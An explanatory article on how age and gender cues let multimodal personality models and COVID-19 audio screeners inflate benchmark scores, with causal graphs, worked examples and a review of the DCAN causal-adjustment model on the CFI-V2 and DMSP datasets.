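# Age and gender shortcuts in multimodal models: inflated benchmark scores and causal adjustment

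## Multimodal models, benchmarks and shortcuts

A multimodal model is a machine-learning model that combines several kinds of input, such as video, sound and text, in one prediction. Researchers build such models to assess people, for instance to estimate a speaker's personality or mood from a recording, or to screen a voice or a scan for signs of disease. If most of the older people in the training data carry a certain label, the model may learn to recognise age and predict the label from that, without learning much about the behaviour or the disease. A test on data from the same source will not expose this shortcut, because age and label are correlated there too. The published score is then higher than the model would get on people for whom the two are not correlated. Some researchers use causal inference, the branch of statistics that separates causes from associations, to try to remove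 the influence of age and gender from such predictions.

Personality prediction from short videos, which is used commercially in automated video interviews, shows the problem well. A job candidate records answers to set questions, software turns the recording into measurements of behaviour, and a model scores the candidate's skills or personality to help the company decide whom to meet. The case study in *Integrating Psychometrics and Computing Perspectives on Bias and Fairness in Affective Computing* (2023) cites a mock-interview experiment by Muralidhar and colleagues, in which the automated assessment often gave men much higher marks than women for qualities such as enthusiasm and competence. Muralidhar's team suspected that the gap came from the training scores, because the people who supplied them may have interpreted social cues through gender stereotypes.

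### From a video to five scores

Most work on the task uses the Big Five, a standard way to describe personality by five traits: openness, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and neuroticism. The model receives a clip of a person talking and outputs a score between 0 and 1 for each trait.

*Debiased Multimodal Personality Understanding through Dual Causal Intervention* (Zhu, Wei and colleagues, 2026) presents a model for this task, the Dual Causal Adjustment Network (DCAN). It has two modules meant to cancel the influence of age, gender and less visible properties of the speaker. The rest of the model uses a common method to turn a recording into a score.

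DCAN first turns each channel into a vector (a list of numbers), using encoders that other researchers had already trained on large general datasets. An encoder called CLIP converts the video frames and the transcript into vectors of 768 numbers. A related encoder, Wav2CLIP, converts a spectrogram of the sound (an image of its energy at each frequency over time) into a vector of 512 numbers. These vectors are useful because similar inputs get similar vectors, though individual numbers need not represent recognizable features such as a smile or a loud voice.

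Vectors of different lengths are awkward to combine, so DCAN multiplies each one by a matrix that it learns in training:

X_m = I_m W_m

Here I_m is the encoder's output for channel m (video, audio or text), W_m is the learned matrix, and X_m is the new vector, in a space shared by all three channels. The two correction modules work on these vectors. DCAN then merges the channels, a step called fusion. It measures how similar the visual vector is to the text vector and to the audio vector, joins both similarities to the visual vector, and passes the result through an attention layer, which learns how much to weight each part. A small final network turns the output into trait scores.

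Kampman, Barezi and colleagues (2018) tested much simpler forms of fusion in *Investigating Audio, Video, and Text Fusion Methods for End-to-End Automatic Personality Prediction*. They first took a weighted average of separate predictions from audio, video and text. They then joined the three channels' vectors into one and trained only the layers on top. Both methods had an average error of 0.097 on a scale from 0 to 1. When they also trained the audio and text networks, the error fell to 0.094. The channels therefore seem to carry some information in combination that a weighted average misses.

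During training, a program compares the model's outputs with the labels, the values the dataset gives as correct, and adjusts the model to reduce the difference. The clips used for this are the training set. Developers set aside a validation set for choosing between versions of the model and a test set for measuring the finished model's performance. A benchmark is a public dataset with a fixed test set and scoring rule, and researchers rank models by their scores on it.

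### Two personality datasets

The most widely used benchmark for the task is ChaLearn First Impressions V2 (CFI-V2), a set of 10,000 clips, each about 15 seconds long, of people speaking English to a camera. *OpenAHBU* (2026), which describes a toolkit for analysing facial behaviour, traces the clips to 3,060 videos on 2,764 YouTube channels and keeps the official split of 6,000 training, 2,000 validation and 2,000 test clips. The clips are from video blogs, not job applications, although they look like video interviews and the organisers later added a label for whether viewers would invite the speaker to an interview.

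Escalante, Kaya and colleagues (2018), in *Explaining First Impressions*, describe how the labels came about. Some 2,500 workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks, looked at pairs of clips and chose the person who seemed friendlier (for extraversion), more authentic (agreeableness), better organised (conscientiousness), more comfortable (the reverse of neuroticism) or more imaginative (openness). The organisers turned 321,684 such pairs into scores with the Bradley–Terry–Luce model. It gives each clip i a strength s_i and sets the probability that a viewer picks clip i over clip j at

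exp(s_i) / (exp(s_i) + exp(s_j)).

Fitting the model finds the strengths that make the recorded choices most probable. A CFI-V2 label is therefore an impression that strangers formed within seconds. When 12 people judged the same 100 pairs, they agreed more than they would by chance, but the entropy of their choices (0 for unanimity, 1 for the greatest disagreement) still ranged from 0.72 for conscientiousness to 0.85 for openness.

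*Person Perception Biases Exposed* (2020) reports that about 45% of the speakers are men and 55% women, and that 86% are Caucasian, 11% African-American and 3% Asian. These labels also record what crowd workers perceived. Escalante and colleagues sorted the speakers into eight age groups by looking at the first image of each video.

Zhu and colleagues built the other dataset, the Demographic-annotated Multimodal Student Personality dataset (DMSP), for research on fairness. It is far smaller, with 839 videos of adolescent students, each showing an interaction between two people. Its labels come from a 28-item questionnaire rather than viewers' comparisons. They follow the Myers–Briggs Type Indicator (MBTI), which has four pairs of opposites (extraversion or introversion, intuition or sensing, feeling or thinking, judging or perceiving). The MBTI normally assigns a person to one side of each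 pair, but DMSP gives a "soft" label between 0 and 1, which makes the task much like the Big Five task, with four outputs instead of five. The dataset records age and gender but not race, and users can change the proportions of each group to make a balanced or deliberately unbalanced sample.

### How age and gender reach the model

A demographic attribute is a property of a person, such as age group, gender or race, as labeled in the dataset. A model can infer the attribute without seeing this label, because the recording of the person contains plenty of evidence.

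The face is the most obvious source of information about age and gender. Pérez Principi, Palmero and colleagues (2019), in *On the Effect of Observed Subject Biases in Apparent Personality Analysis*, trained a network to recognise gender on a separate collection of face photographs and then ran it on the First Impressions clips. It reached an F1 score of 0.90, where F1 combines missed cases and false alarms and a perfect classifier scores 1. Appearance also predicts the personality labels fairly well. The visual channel in Kampman and colleagues' model received one random frame per clip, so it had no access to gestures or changes of expression, yet its average error (0.104) was smaller than that of the audio channel (0.106) or the text channel (0.113). A single frame shows the speaker's approximate age and apparent gender, but it also shows their facial expression, clothes and surroundings,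 and the experiment does not separate these influences.

Pitch and timbre also carry cues to a speaker's age and gender. Men's voices are lower on average than women's, and voices change with age. Timbre is the quality of a voice that stays steady whatever the speaker is talking about. DCAN's audio encoder output contains enough of this information that Zhu and colleagues average the output over a clip and store a typical sound vector for each combination of race, gender and age.

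Word choice is a weaker signal but still a measurable one. For each word w and each demographic group l, Zhu and colleagues compute

P(w|l) = N(w,l) / N(l),

where N(w,l) is how often the word occurs in that group's transcripts and N(l) is the number of those transcripts. The word's bias score is the difference between its highest and lowest value across the groups. Suppose a slang word has a value of 0.30 among speakers under 25 and 0.05 among those over 60, with the other groups in between. Its bias score is 0.25, and a transcript that contains it is evidence of a young speaker.

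Hiding the cue in one channel therefore achieves little. Blurring every face leaves the cue in the voices and words, and disguising the voices as well still leaves it in the words. *Bias in Multimodal AI* (2020), which introduced the recruitment testbed *FairCVtest*, similarly found that commonly used learning methods readily expose sensitive information about candidates. This does not necessarily mean that a model's predictions depend on that information.

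### Shortcuts and spurious correlations

Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020), in *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, grouped several older observations under the name "shortcut learning". Machine-learning researchers had written about dataset bias and the Clever Hans effect, named after a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was responding to its questioner's body language. Psychologists who studied animals had described unintended cue learning. Geirhos and colleagues recount the story of rats that appeared to tell colours apart in a maze, despite their poor colour vision, but were smelling the paint.

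Their own demonstration uses pictures of stars and moons. In the training images, stars always appeared at the top right or bottom left, and moons at the top left or bottom right. A simple network trained on these images did well on new ones with the same arrangement, but when the experimenters moved the shapes to other positions, it did no better than random guessing. The network had learned to tell stars from moons by position rather than shape, since both worked equally well in the training images. Counting white pixels would also have worked, because the moons were smaller.

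A shortcut is a rule that predicts the label in the training data from a cue other than the one the task is about, and that fails on data where the cue no longer predicts the label. Standard benchmarks are poorly suited to finding shortcuts because their makers usually split one pool of data at random. The training and test sets then follow the same distribution, so any cue that works in one also works in the other. Geirhos and colleagues cite a pneumonia detector that did well on X-rays from the hospitals in its training data but surprisingly badly on scans from new hospitals. It had learned to identify the hospital, for example from a metal token visible in the image, which helped it predict pneumonia because rates differed between hospitals.

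Shortcuts often arise from a spurious correlation, a tendency of two things to vary together although neither causes the other. Ice cream sales and drownings, for example, both rise in hot weather. A shortcut is a rule that a particular model has learned, so a spurious correlation in the training data does not guarantee that the model relies on it. Geirhos and colleagues stress that collecting more data of the same kind does not remove the opportunity for a shortcut, because a large dataset can repeat the same pattern many times.

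Zhu and colleagues use three speakers to illustrate how a shortcut can mislead a personality model. The training data include two white women with gentle voices who are labeled as highly agreeable, and the model then wrongly predicts high agreeableness for a third white woman. In the real CFI-V2 labels, however, Escalante and colleagues found almost no correlation between being female and agreeableness (−0.02), and clearer but still modest correlations with extraversion (0.21) and openness (0.17). Pérez Principi and colleagues found that viewers rated older speakers as more conscientious, and from about the mid-thirties on as less open and less extraverted. They estimated the ages by machine, so the trend is approximate.

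CFI-V2 also offers a shortcut through the identity of the speaker. Most source videos supply several clips, which are spread across the three sets, so 84% of the test clips share a source video with at least one training clip. Labels for clips from the same video have an average standard deviation of 0.07, compared with roughly 0.15 across the dataset. A model that recognises a face, a voice or a living room from training can therefore make a fair estimate of the label.

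### Why accuracy scores lie so close together

The usual score on both datasets is "accuracy", which here means one minus the mean absolute error. For a single trait,

accuracy = 1 − (1/N) Σ |p_i − y_i|,

where p_i is the prediction for clip i, y_i is its label and N is the number of clips. If the label is 0.60 and the model predicts 0.52, the error for that clip is 0.08. Researchers then average over the traits. An accuracy of 0.92 does not mean that 92% of the predictions are right. It means that they miss by 0.08 on average.

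An error of that size is larger than it sounds, because most of the labels lie near the middle of the scale. Escalante and colleagues calculated what a program would score on the test set if it ignored the video and always predicted the average label. The scores range from 0.8745 for conscientiousness to 0.8935 for agreeableness, with a mean of 0.881 over the five traits. Kampman and colleagues obtained nearly the same figure, 0.8835, on the validation clips. These scores follow from the spread of the labels. In a bell-shaped distribution, the average distance from the mean is about 0.8 standard deviations, so a standard deviation of 0.15 gives an average error of about 0.12, or a score of about 0.88.

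A model must therefore score above 0.88 on CFI-V2 to beat the constant guess. The table compares that guess with results from Zhu and colleagues. R² is the share of the variation in the labels that the predictions explain, and the last column gives the share of the constant guess's error that each model removes.

| Prediction on CFI-V2 | Accuracy | R² | Error removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always the average label | 0.881 | about 0 | 0% |
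| DCAN, text only | 0.879 | 0.07 | −2% |
| DCAN, sound only | 0.891 | 0.17 | 8% |
| DCAN, video frames only | 0.914 | 0.50 | 27% |
| PMGRT, the runner-up | 0.920 | 0.53 | 33% |
| DCAN, all channels | 0.921 | 0.54 | 34% |

The text-only model accounts for 7% of the variation and scores 0.879, which looks respectable beside 0.921 but is 0.002 lower than a guess that uses no input. It can still have a positive R² because R² depends on squared errors, so a model can improve it by avoiding some large misses while making many small ones. The 0.002 gap may also reflect small differences in procedure, since two research groups calculated the scores. If the errors keep the same bell shape, the mean absolute error shrinks in proportion to √(1 − R²), so accounting for 7% of the variation would raise accuracy by only about 0.004.

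The same compression narrows the gaps between good models. The nine competing models that Zhu and colleagues tested on CFI-V2 all scored between 0.912 and 0.920, while their R² ranged from 0.43 to 0.53. DCAN beat the next-best model by 0.0012, or about a thousandth of the scale per prediction. On DMSP, DCAN scores 0.929 with all channels and 0.925 with the transcript alone. Zhu and colleagues don't report the score of a constant guess for that dataset, so it is unclear how much of the 0.925 comes from the transcript rather than the narrow spread of the labels.

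The system that won Escalante and colleagues' 2017 competition had accuracies of 0.91 to 0.92 on the five traits. Escalante and colleagues adapted it to predict only whether a speaker was above or below average on each trait, which gives a better sense of how difficult the task is. The adapted system was right 76% of the time, compared with about 50% for guessing.

None of these measures shows which cues a model used. In *Perception or Prejudice*, Kang, Yan and colleagues (2026) examined this in 27 multimodal language models, general-purpose systems that accept video as well as text. They asked each model to rate the speakers in 1,104 test videos from CFI-V2 and to answer multiple-choice questions about what each speaker did and when. Across all the models, 51% of the correct ratings came with a failure on the questions about cues. Among the best proprietary models, the share was still around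 15%. A model might respond to a gesture but fail to locate it in time, so these figures probably overstate how often a rating had no basis in behaviour. They also don't show what the ungrounded ratings were based on, and age and gender are only two possibilities.

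## When an age or gender cue is spurious

A model can be right to use a person's age or gender. Breast cancer is much more common in women than in men, so a patient's sex is useful evidence in diagnosing it. But a correlation between sex and a disease can also come from the way researchers recruited their patients, in which case it does not hold for people from elsewhere. Judging whether a cue is spurious requires knowing how the correlation arose and what the model is meant to predict.

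The word "spurious" has two meanings in this literature. In the statistical sense, which *The Pragmatic Frames of Spurious Correlations in Machine Learning* (2024) sets out, a correlation is spurious if changing one variable would not change the other, as with ice cream sales and drownings. In machine learning, the word often means that a correlation is unlikely to hold in other data. *Informativeness and Invariance* (2022), which notes both meanings, gives the example of texts in which pizza tends to get praise and sushi criticism. A model could learn to predict sentiment from the food, and it would fail on texts by people with the opposite tastes.

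A correlation can be spurious in one sense but not the other. Dyeing grey hair does not change the risk of heart disease, so the correlation between grey hair and heart disease is spurious in the statistical sense. It is still dependable, because both become more common with age in practically every population.

### Five causal explanations

A causal graph uses arrows to show which variables directly influence which others. In each of the five graphs below, a person's age or gender helps predict the label for a different reason.

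The attribute may influence both the recording and the label:

recording ← age → label

An age cue is spurious when age is a confounder, meaning that it influences both the input and the label and so links them without either causing the other. For example, voices change with age, and if people also become more conscientious as they get older, older voices will go with higher conscientiousness scores even if nothing about the voice expresses conscientiousness. Zhu and colleagues treat age, gender and race as confounders in DCAN.

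Recruitment can link an attribute to a label even if neither influences the other:

age → included in the dataset ← label

Veitch, D'Amour and colleagues (2021), in *Counterfactual Invariance to Spurious Correlations*, describe a hypothetical collection of reviews that covers only films with at least 100 reviews. If most romantic comedies reach that number but only excellent horror films do, the horror films in the collection will have unusually good ratings. Brown, Tomasev and colleagues (2022), in *Detecting Shortcut Learning for Fair Medical AI using Shortcut Testing*, deliberately strengthened a link between age and diagnosis by choosing which patients to include. In a public collection of chest X-rays, patients with an effusion (fluid around the lungs) were on average about 3 years older than the others. The researchers left out mostly older patients without an effusion and younger patients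 with one, which widened the gap to 11.2 years without changing any patient's age, X-ray or diagnosis. Recruitment had a similar effect in a study that tried to detect COVID-19 from recorded voices.

Gender or age can also affect the label through the people who assign it:

gender → video → viewer's impression → label

A viewer who expects women to be sociable may give a woman a higher extraversion score than a man who behaves in the same way. In *A Primer on Causal and Statistical Dataset Biases*, Jones and Glocker (2025) call unequal labelling in medicine "annotation disparity". In their example, a language model extracts diagnoses from radiology reports, and the quality of the labels depends on the language of the report.

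In many tasks the thing to be predicted comes first and causes the behaviour in the recording:

illness → slow speech ← age

Even if age and an illness are unrelated in the population, they can be correlated among people who sound alike, so knowing a person's age can help a model interpret their speech. Suppose that 10% of people of every age have an illness that slows speech. Among the ill, 80% speak slowly, compared with 40% of healthy older people and 10% of healthy younger people. A younger person who speaks slowly then has a 47% chance of being ill, and an older person an 18% chance. A model that could not tell their ages would give both of them a 26% chance, assuming equal numbers of older and younger people in the population.

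Finally, the attribute may carry real information about risk:

sex → disease → scan

Besides breast cancer, Brown and colleagues mention androgenetic alopecia (hereditary hair loss), which is more common in men, and melanoma, which is more common in people with lighter skin. Since sex usually affects a scan in other ways too, this graph has the same arrows as the one for a confounder. The two graphs differ in what the arrow from the attribute to the disease represents. Jones and Glocker describe a dataset in which race predicts disease because access to healthcare is unequal. That correlation would hold in other hospitals with the same inequality and can improve predictions there, but they mark it as an unfair path that a model should not use.

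The data alone cannot show which graph is right, because Jones and Glocker point out that one can construct opposing causal models that fit any training set equally well. *Rethinking Fair Representation Learning for Performance-Sensitive Tasks* (2024) gives the example of a chest X-ray dataset with a greater proportion of ill men than ill women. The excess may come from physiology, demographic differences or past inequalities in care, and someone who knows the field has to determine the cause.

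Veitch and colleagues also leave it to the analyst to decide which correlations are spurious, but they give an exact condition for the clearest case. Let Z be the attribute, Y the label, X the input, and X* the part of the input that the attribute does not influence. The association between Y and Z is "purely spurious" if

Y ⊥ X | X*, Z,

which means that someone who already knows Z and X* can learn nothing more about Y from the rest of the input. A change of timbre that comes with age and has nothing to do with the illness meets this condition. Slow speech does not, because it is a symptom even in a person whose age is known. A method that removed everything age affects would remove the symptom as well.

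### How viewers rated the speakers in CFI-V2

The viewers who rated the CFI-V2 clips could see and hear each speaker's gender and approximate age, so their ratings may reflect stereotypes. *Person Perception Biases Exposed* compares the viewers' original choices between two clips with the final scores. The table shows the results for pairs of a man and a woman (at least 152,000 for each trait) and pairs of an African-American and a Caucasian speaker (at least 56,000).

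| | Viewers chose the woman | Woman has the higher score | Viewers chose the Caucasian speaker | Caucasian speaker has the higher score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Openness | 53.6% | 59.6% | 53.6% | 59.1% |
| Conscientiousness | 52.1% | 54.5% | 53.2% | 56.6% |
| Extraversion | 55.3% | 61.6% | 52.9% | 55.9% |
| Agreeableness | 49.7% | 48.4% | 52.4% | 56.6% |
| Emotional stability | 51.4% | 52.7% | 52.2% | 55.5% |
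| Invitation to interview | 51.8% | 53.6% | 53.0% | 56.8% |

The original choices are fairly even, but the differences are larger in the final scores. *Person Perception Biases Exposed* attributes this increase to the conversion from choices to scores, and warns that the conversion may strengthen stereotypes. But some of the increase would appear even if the conversion were perfect. If every woman had a 55% chance of being chosen over every man, a correct model would give every woman a slightly higher score than every man. The woman would then rank higher in 100% of the pairs, because counting who ranks higher ignores how small the difference is.

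Pérez Principi and colleagues report that among Caucasian speakers, women average 0.51 for extraversion and men 0.44, a gap of about half a standard deviation. For openness, women average 0.60 and men 0.54. The pattern is different among African-American speakers, and a correction that treated all women alike would miss this. In that group, women and men both average 0.52 for openness, and men score slightly higher for conscientiousness (0.50 against 0.48) and agreeableness (0.54 against 0.51).

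The interview ratings depend on the combination of age and gender. Escalante and colleagues counted a speaker as invited if the score was above the overall mean. By this measure, viewers invited 56% of the women and 49.5% of the men, and 54% of the Caucasian speakers and 44% of the African-American speakers. The rate for women peaked at ages 19 to 24 and then fell, while the rate for men rose steadily through working age. The system that won the 2017 competition learned much the same pattern. Its predictions for men over 25 closely matched the viewers' ratings, but its predictions for women peaked later, at ages 25 to 32.

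Attractiveness may explain part of this. *Person Perception Biases Exposed* found that, in pairs of Caucasian speakers of the same gender, viewers tended to prefer the speaker whose face a neural network had rated as more attractive, especially when both were women. As the age difference grew, viewers tended to favour the older of two men for most traits and the younger of two women.

These figures do not prove that the viewers were prejudiced. Pérez Principi and colleagues note that the gender gap could also reflect the sample, since the women who post video blogs might really be more outgoing than the men who do. To separate the two explanations, an experimenter would have to change a speaker's apparent gender and keep the behaviour the same. Research by Olivola and Todorov, described in the field survey *First Impressions* (2018), does give some reason to suspect the viewers. Judges who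 inferred strangers' characteristics from appearance were generally less accurate than they would have been if they had ignored it.

Newer benchmarks inherit any bias in the labels they reuse. For example, Kang and colleagues convert the CFI-V2 scores into five levels, which they use as the correct answers for multimodal language models.

### Impressions and questionnaires need different graphs

In CFI-V2 the video comes before the label, because the label is an impression of the video. Liu, Chaudhary and Wang (2023), in *Towards Trustworthy and Aligned Machine Learning*, propose this reading for image datasets in general: the pixels cause the annotators to label an image in a certain way. For CFI-V2 the graph is

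gender → video → viewers' ratings.

DCAN is meant to estimate P(Y | do(X)), where do(X) means setting X by intervention rather than observing its value. An intervention on X cuts the arrows that lead into X and keeps those that lead out of it. For example, an editor could give a male speaker a woman's face and voice, keep his words and gestures, and show the clip to new viewers. If they see women as more extraverted, they will give the edited clip a higher extraversion score. The stereotype is therefore part of the video's effect on the label, and a model that estimated this effect perfectly would reproduce the stereotype.

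However, the viewers watched the whole clip, while DCAN works from a summary that its encoders produce. Gender can influence the ratings through details missing from the summary, and this part of its influence bypasses the model's input. Adjusting for gender could remove that part, but would leave the stereotypes that act through the summary.

Whether those stereotypes are a fault in the model depends on its purpose. Escalante and colleagues wanted to learn what shapes first impressions, and said that reducing bias was not their goal at that stage. Gender is a legitimate cue here, since it may well affect impressions. Pérez Principi and colleagues added estimates of personal attributes to their model to improve its predictions. Estimated age raised average accuracy slightly, but estimated ethnicity lowered it. These cues become a problem when an employer treats the output as a measurement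 of a candidate's personality. *Knowing You at First Glance* (2026), which presents a system for predicting impressions from faces, warns that its outputs do not reflect intrinsic personality and should not inform high-stakes decisions.

DMSP is different because its labels come from a questionnaire. The student's personality plausibly influences both the answers and the behaviour on camera:

questionnaire score ← personality → behaviour in the video ← age and gender

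Age and gender may also influence personality itself, or how students answer the questionnaire. But editing a video would not change the questionnaire score. Unless the recorded conversation affected the answers, the video has no effect on the score, and P(Y | do(X)) is the overall distribution of scores. A model that estimated it correctly would make the same prediction for every student. To tell students apart, a model has to infer personality from its effects on behaviour, and intervening on the video would break that association.

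Zhu and colleagues use one graph for both datasets. In it, the video influences an internal representation, which influences the trait, and demographic attributes influence both the video and the trait. The paper explains the arrows from video to representation to trait as feature extraction and classification, which are steps inside the model, but the arrows from age, gender and race are claims about people and labels. A graph of how the labels arose would run from the video to the label in CFI-V2 and from personality to the video in DMSP. DCAN may still predict well on either dataset, but its formula cannot have the same causal meaning in both.

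The direction of the arrows also affects what it would mean to remove the influence of gender. Veitch and colleagues call a predictor f counterfactually invariant if its output would stay the same had the attribute been different and everything else equal:

f(X(z)) = f(X(z′)).

X(z) is the input that would have arisen with the attribute set to z. Nobody can observe the same person with both values, but Veitch and colleagues derive patterns that such a predictor must show in ordinary data. If the input causes the label, as in CFI-V2, the predictions must have the same distribution for men and women, provided that clip selection has not linked gender to the label. If the label causes the input, as is roughly true in DMSP, the predictions must have the same distribution for men and women with the same label.

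The two requirements generally conflict. If boys and girls in DMSP have different average questionnaire scores, a model that predicts the same average for both would lose accurate information. Even meeting the right group-level requirement does not guarantee invariance, which concerns individuals.

### Keeping or removing demographic information

The case for keeping age and sex is clearest where they carry real information about risk, as in breast cancer or hereditary hair loss. Brown and colleagues warn that ignoring them may make diagnoses worse. Reducing the age information in their effusion model made it slightly fairer but less accurate. *No Fair Lunch* (2023) makes a similar case for biological differences in how a disease appears, which correspond to the graph for slow speech. The same sign may mean different things in different groups, so developers may sometimes be right to encourage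 a model to use age or sex.

Even real risk information can harm atypical patients. Suppose that 1 in 100 women and 1 in 10,000 men in a clinic have breast cancer, and that a scan finding is 20 times as common in people with the disease as in those without it. After such a finding, the probability of cancer is about 17% for a woman and 0.2% for a man. Both figures are correct, but a clinic that followed up only cases above 1% would miss every man with cancer who had this finding and no other. Brown and colleagues expect shortcuts to make such errors more frequent, for example in men with breast cancer or dark-skinned people with melanoma.

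The case for removing an age or gender cue is strongest where recruitment or biased labelling created its correlation with the label. Jones and Glocker tested biased labelling on 11 combinations of a medical image dataset and an attribute. In one group of patients, they relabelled a random 25% of the ill as healthy, then trained disease classifiers on these labels and tested them on the correct ones. They also measured how well a separate classifier could recognise the group, using the AUC, which is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for perfect separation. Where the AUC was below 0.9, the false labels caused no significant loss of accuracy, because the models could not easily tell the groups apart and applied what they learned from correctly labelled patients to the mislabelled group. As the groups became easier to recognise, accuracy fell further for the mislabelled group. Gender is easy to recognise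 in a video, so a personality model may similarly reproduce raters' stereotypes.

Removing information about an attribute may also be justified when the attribute affects the label through social conditions, as race does when access to healthcare is unequal. Doing so does not always make the model less accurate. Brown and colleagues treated race as a social category in their study of a model that detects an enlarged heart on X-rays. Models with less information about race tended to be fairer, and some were as accurate as the original.

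Brown and colleagues propose a practical test that does not require a complete causal graph. They call an effect of the attribute a shortcut if it affects fairness without considerably improving performance, and the user decides how much improvement counts as considerable. But the result depends on the test data. In the X-ray sample with the artificially widened age gap, the models scored slightly higher than in the original sample because age had become more informative. A cue created by how patients were recruited can therefore appear useful unless the test patients resemble those the model will be used on.

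Jones and Glocker prove a more general limit on removal. They divide an image into features that the disease causes, x_Z, and features that the attribute causes, x_A. With y as the label, they call a dataset unbiased if

p(y | x_Z) = p(y | x_Z, x_A),

so that signs of age or gender add nothing once the signs of disease are known. If the training data satisfy this equation, an ideal model already ignores x_A and there is nothing to remove. If the test data violate it, removing x_A discards information that would have improved the predictions. Removal can thus make a difference without doing harm only if the training data violate the equation and the test data satisfy it, which is impossible when both follow the same distribution. On an ordinary benchmark, where the training and test clips come from one pool, an ideal model cannot gain accuracy by giving up a predictive cue. The benefit can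 appear only on data in which the correlation has weakened or disappeared.

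## How a demographic cue inflates a benchmark score

Benchmark inflation is the part of a test score that disappears once the test data no longer link a cue to the label. Measuring it takes two tests of the same model, one on the original test set and one on people for whom, say, gender and the label are unrelated:

inflation = score on the original test − score without the link.

An inflated score may still accurately describe how the model performs on people like those in the benchmark. It misleads only readers who take it as a measure of how well the model recognises behaviour or disease, or as a prediction of its performance on a different population.

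### A worked example

Suppose a dataset has equal numbers of women and men, each labelled high or low in extraversion. The label is high for 80% of the women and 20% of the men. The videos also contain a behavioural cue, lively gestures, which agrees with the label 70% of the time in both groups.

Of 100 women, 80 have a high label, and 24 of those 80 gesture little. Of the 20 women with a low label, 14 gesture little. So although gesturing little is more common with a low label, 24 of the 38 women who gesture little (63%) have a high one. The best guess for a woman is therefore "high" however much she gestures, and by the same arithmetic the best guess for a man is "low", so the most accurate predictor uses gender alone.

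| Test data | Gender alone | Behaviour alone |
|---|---|---|
| Same link: 80% of women and 20% of men have a high label | 80% | 70% |
| No link: 50% of each | 50% | 70% |
| Reversed link: 20% of women and 80% of men | 20% | 70% |

The benchmark ranks the gender rule above the behavioural rule, even though the gender rule's score is inflated by 30 points and the behavioural rule's score is not inflated. Training also favours the gender rule, because the training data contain the same link as the benchmark.

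Many medical studies report the AUC (or ROC-AUC) instead of accuracy. The AUC is the probability that the model scores a randomly chosen person with the condition higher than a randomly chosen person without it. Under this measure, the best model in the example does use behaviour. It gives a probability of 90% to a lively woman, 63% to a quiet woman, 37% to a lively man and 10% to a quiet man. Its AUC is 0.86 on the benchmark but only 0.70 among women or among men, since gender doesn't help rank one woman against another. Where gender and the label are unrelated, the model's AUC falls to 0.60, which is worse than the 0.70 from behaviour alone, because the model still ranks every woman above every man. A large gap between the overall AUC and the AUC within each group is therefore a warning sign of inflation.

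### The predicted effect of removing a shortcut

Replacing the gender rule with the behavioural rule lowers the score by 10 points on the original test, but raises it by 20 points where the link is absent and by 50 where it is reversed. Removing a shortcut that also works on the test set should generally lower the benchmark score and raise the score on shifted data, meaning test data in which the attribute relates differently to the label. A higher score on the original test, such as DCAN's on CFI-V2, needs some other explanation.

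*Escaping the SpuriVerse* (2025) describes fine-tuning two vision-language models, which take images and text, on training sets with a growing share of examples built around spurious correlations. The models became more accurate on test examples of this kind, even when the type of correlation was absent from training, but less accurate on ordinary examples.

The prediction can fail in several ways. One is that the model has learned the shortcut instead of a better pattern. Suppose a subtle combination of gestures and tone would predict extraversion correctly 85% of the time. Training adjusts a network to reduce its errors, so once gender has eliminated most of them, the network is less likely to learn the harder pattern. Removing gender could then raise the score even on the original test. This is consistent with Jones and Glocker's proof, which concerns an ideal model that already uses all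 the available evidence.

Small test sets can also hide the effect or produce a false one. If a model is right about 75% of the time, its score will vary by about 6 percentage points (one standard error) between random test sets of 50 people, and retraining it from a different random start adds more variation. The official test set may also already differ from the training set, in which case the prediction implies a higher score on it. A crude method may remove useful information along with the shortcut, which lowers the score on both kinds of data.

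### COVID-19 in recorded voices

During the pandemic, many researchers tried to detect COVID-19 from coughs and voices recorded on ordinary phones. Coppock, Nicholson and colleagues (2023), in *Audio-based AI classifiers show no evidence of improved COVID-19 screening*, counted 93 papers that reported evidence that this was possible, 44 of them with an AUC or F1 above 0.90. They then tested the idea on a much larger scale as part of the UK government's pandemic response.

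Between March 2021 and March 2022, 67,842 volunteers recorded a spoken sentence, a series of sharp breaths and some coughs. All had a recent PCR result, and 23,514 had tested positive. Some came from Test and Trace, the national testing service, which mostly tested people because they had symptoms. Others came from REACT, a survey that tested a random sample of the population and supplied a larger share of uninfected people. As a result, symptoms and infection were much more closely correlated among the volunteers (0.66) than they would be in a general population with 2% infected (0.15). This is the same recruitment effect described in the previous section, but with symptoms instead of age.

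Coppock and colleagues first split the volunteers at random, with nobody in both the training and test sets. Their best model, a neural network pre-trained on about two million audio clips, reached an AUC of 0.846 from the spoken sentence.

A matched test set contained 907 infected and 907 uninfected people, with equal numbers of each for every combination of recruitment source, ten-year age band, gender and six health items, such as cough, sore throat and asthma. None of these variables, alone or together, could therefore predict infection, and the AUC fell to 0.619.

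The models that scored 0.619 and 0.846 were trained on different data, so the test set was not the only thing that changed. But matching the training data as well made little difference. Trained on 2,599 infected and 2,599 matched uninfected people, the model scored 0.635 on the matched test. On another matched test, of people who joined after late November 2021, it scored 0.604, slightly below the 0.621 reached without matched training. If the symptom shortcut had kept the model from learning a strong acoustic sign of infection, training without the shortcut should have let it learn that sign, although the matched training set may have been too small.

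Coppock and colleagues think that symptoms, more than age or gender, drive the drop. They matched on all of these at once, so their results don't show how much of it comes from age and gender. The drop also overstates the inflation, because COVID-19 causes coughs, and matching on coughs removes this real evidence as well as the extra correlation that recruitment created.

A test set that simulates the general population gives a better idea of how the model would do in use. In this one, 65% of the infected people had symptoms, compared with 20% of the uninfected. The audio model scored 0.733. A simple model that used questionnaire answers about symptoms, along with age, gender, ethnicity and smoking, scored 0.757, and a model with both kinds of input scored 0.787. The recordings therefore added a little to the questionnaire but could not replace it.

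Even the AUC of 0.62 that remained after matching may not reflect infection. In an exploratory test, Coppock and colleagues replaced each infected person's recording with the most similar recording from an uninfected person. A simpler classifier's AUC fell from 0.60 to 0.55, still above the 0.50 expected by chance. Because the substitutes came from uninfected people, the remaining signal presumably came from something other than infection, such as the recording environment or unreported symptoms. The researchers do not regard this as conclusive.

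Recording equipment can also create a shortcut, and matching people on age, gender and symptoms would not necessarily remove it. In an earlier COVID-19 detection competition, every recording with a sample rate below 12 kHz came from an infected person, according to *A summary of the ComParE COVID-19 challenges*. The early version of the collection software allowed these low rates, and the organisers had excluded all uninfected people from the period when it was in use because the survey question about test results was unclear.

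### Age and gender on their own

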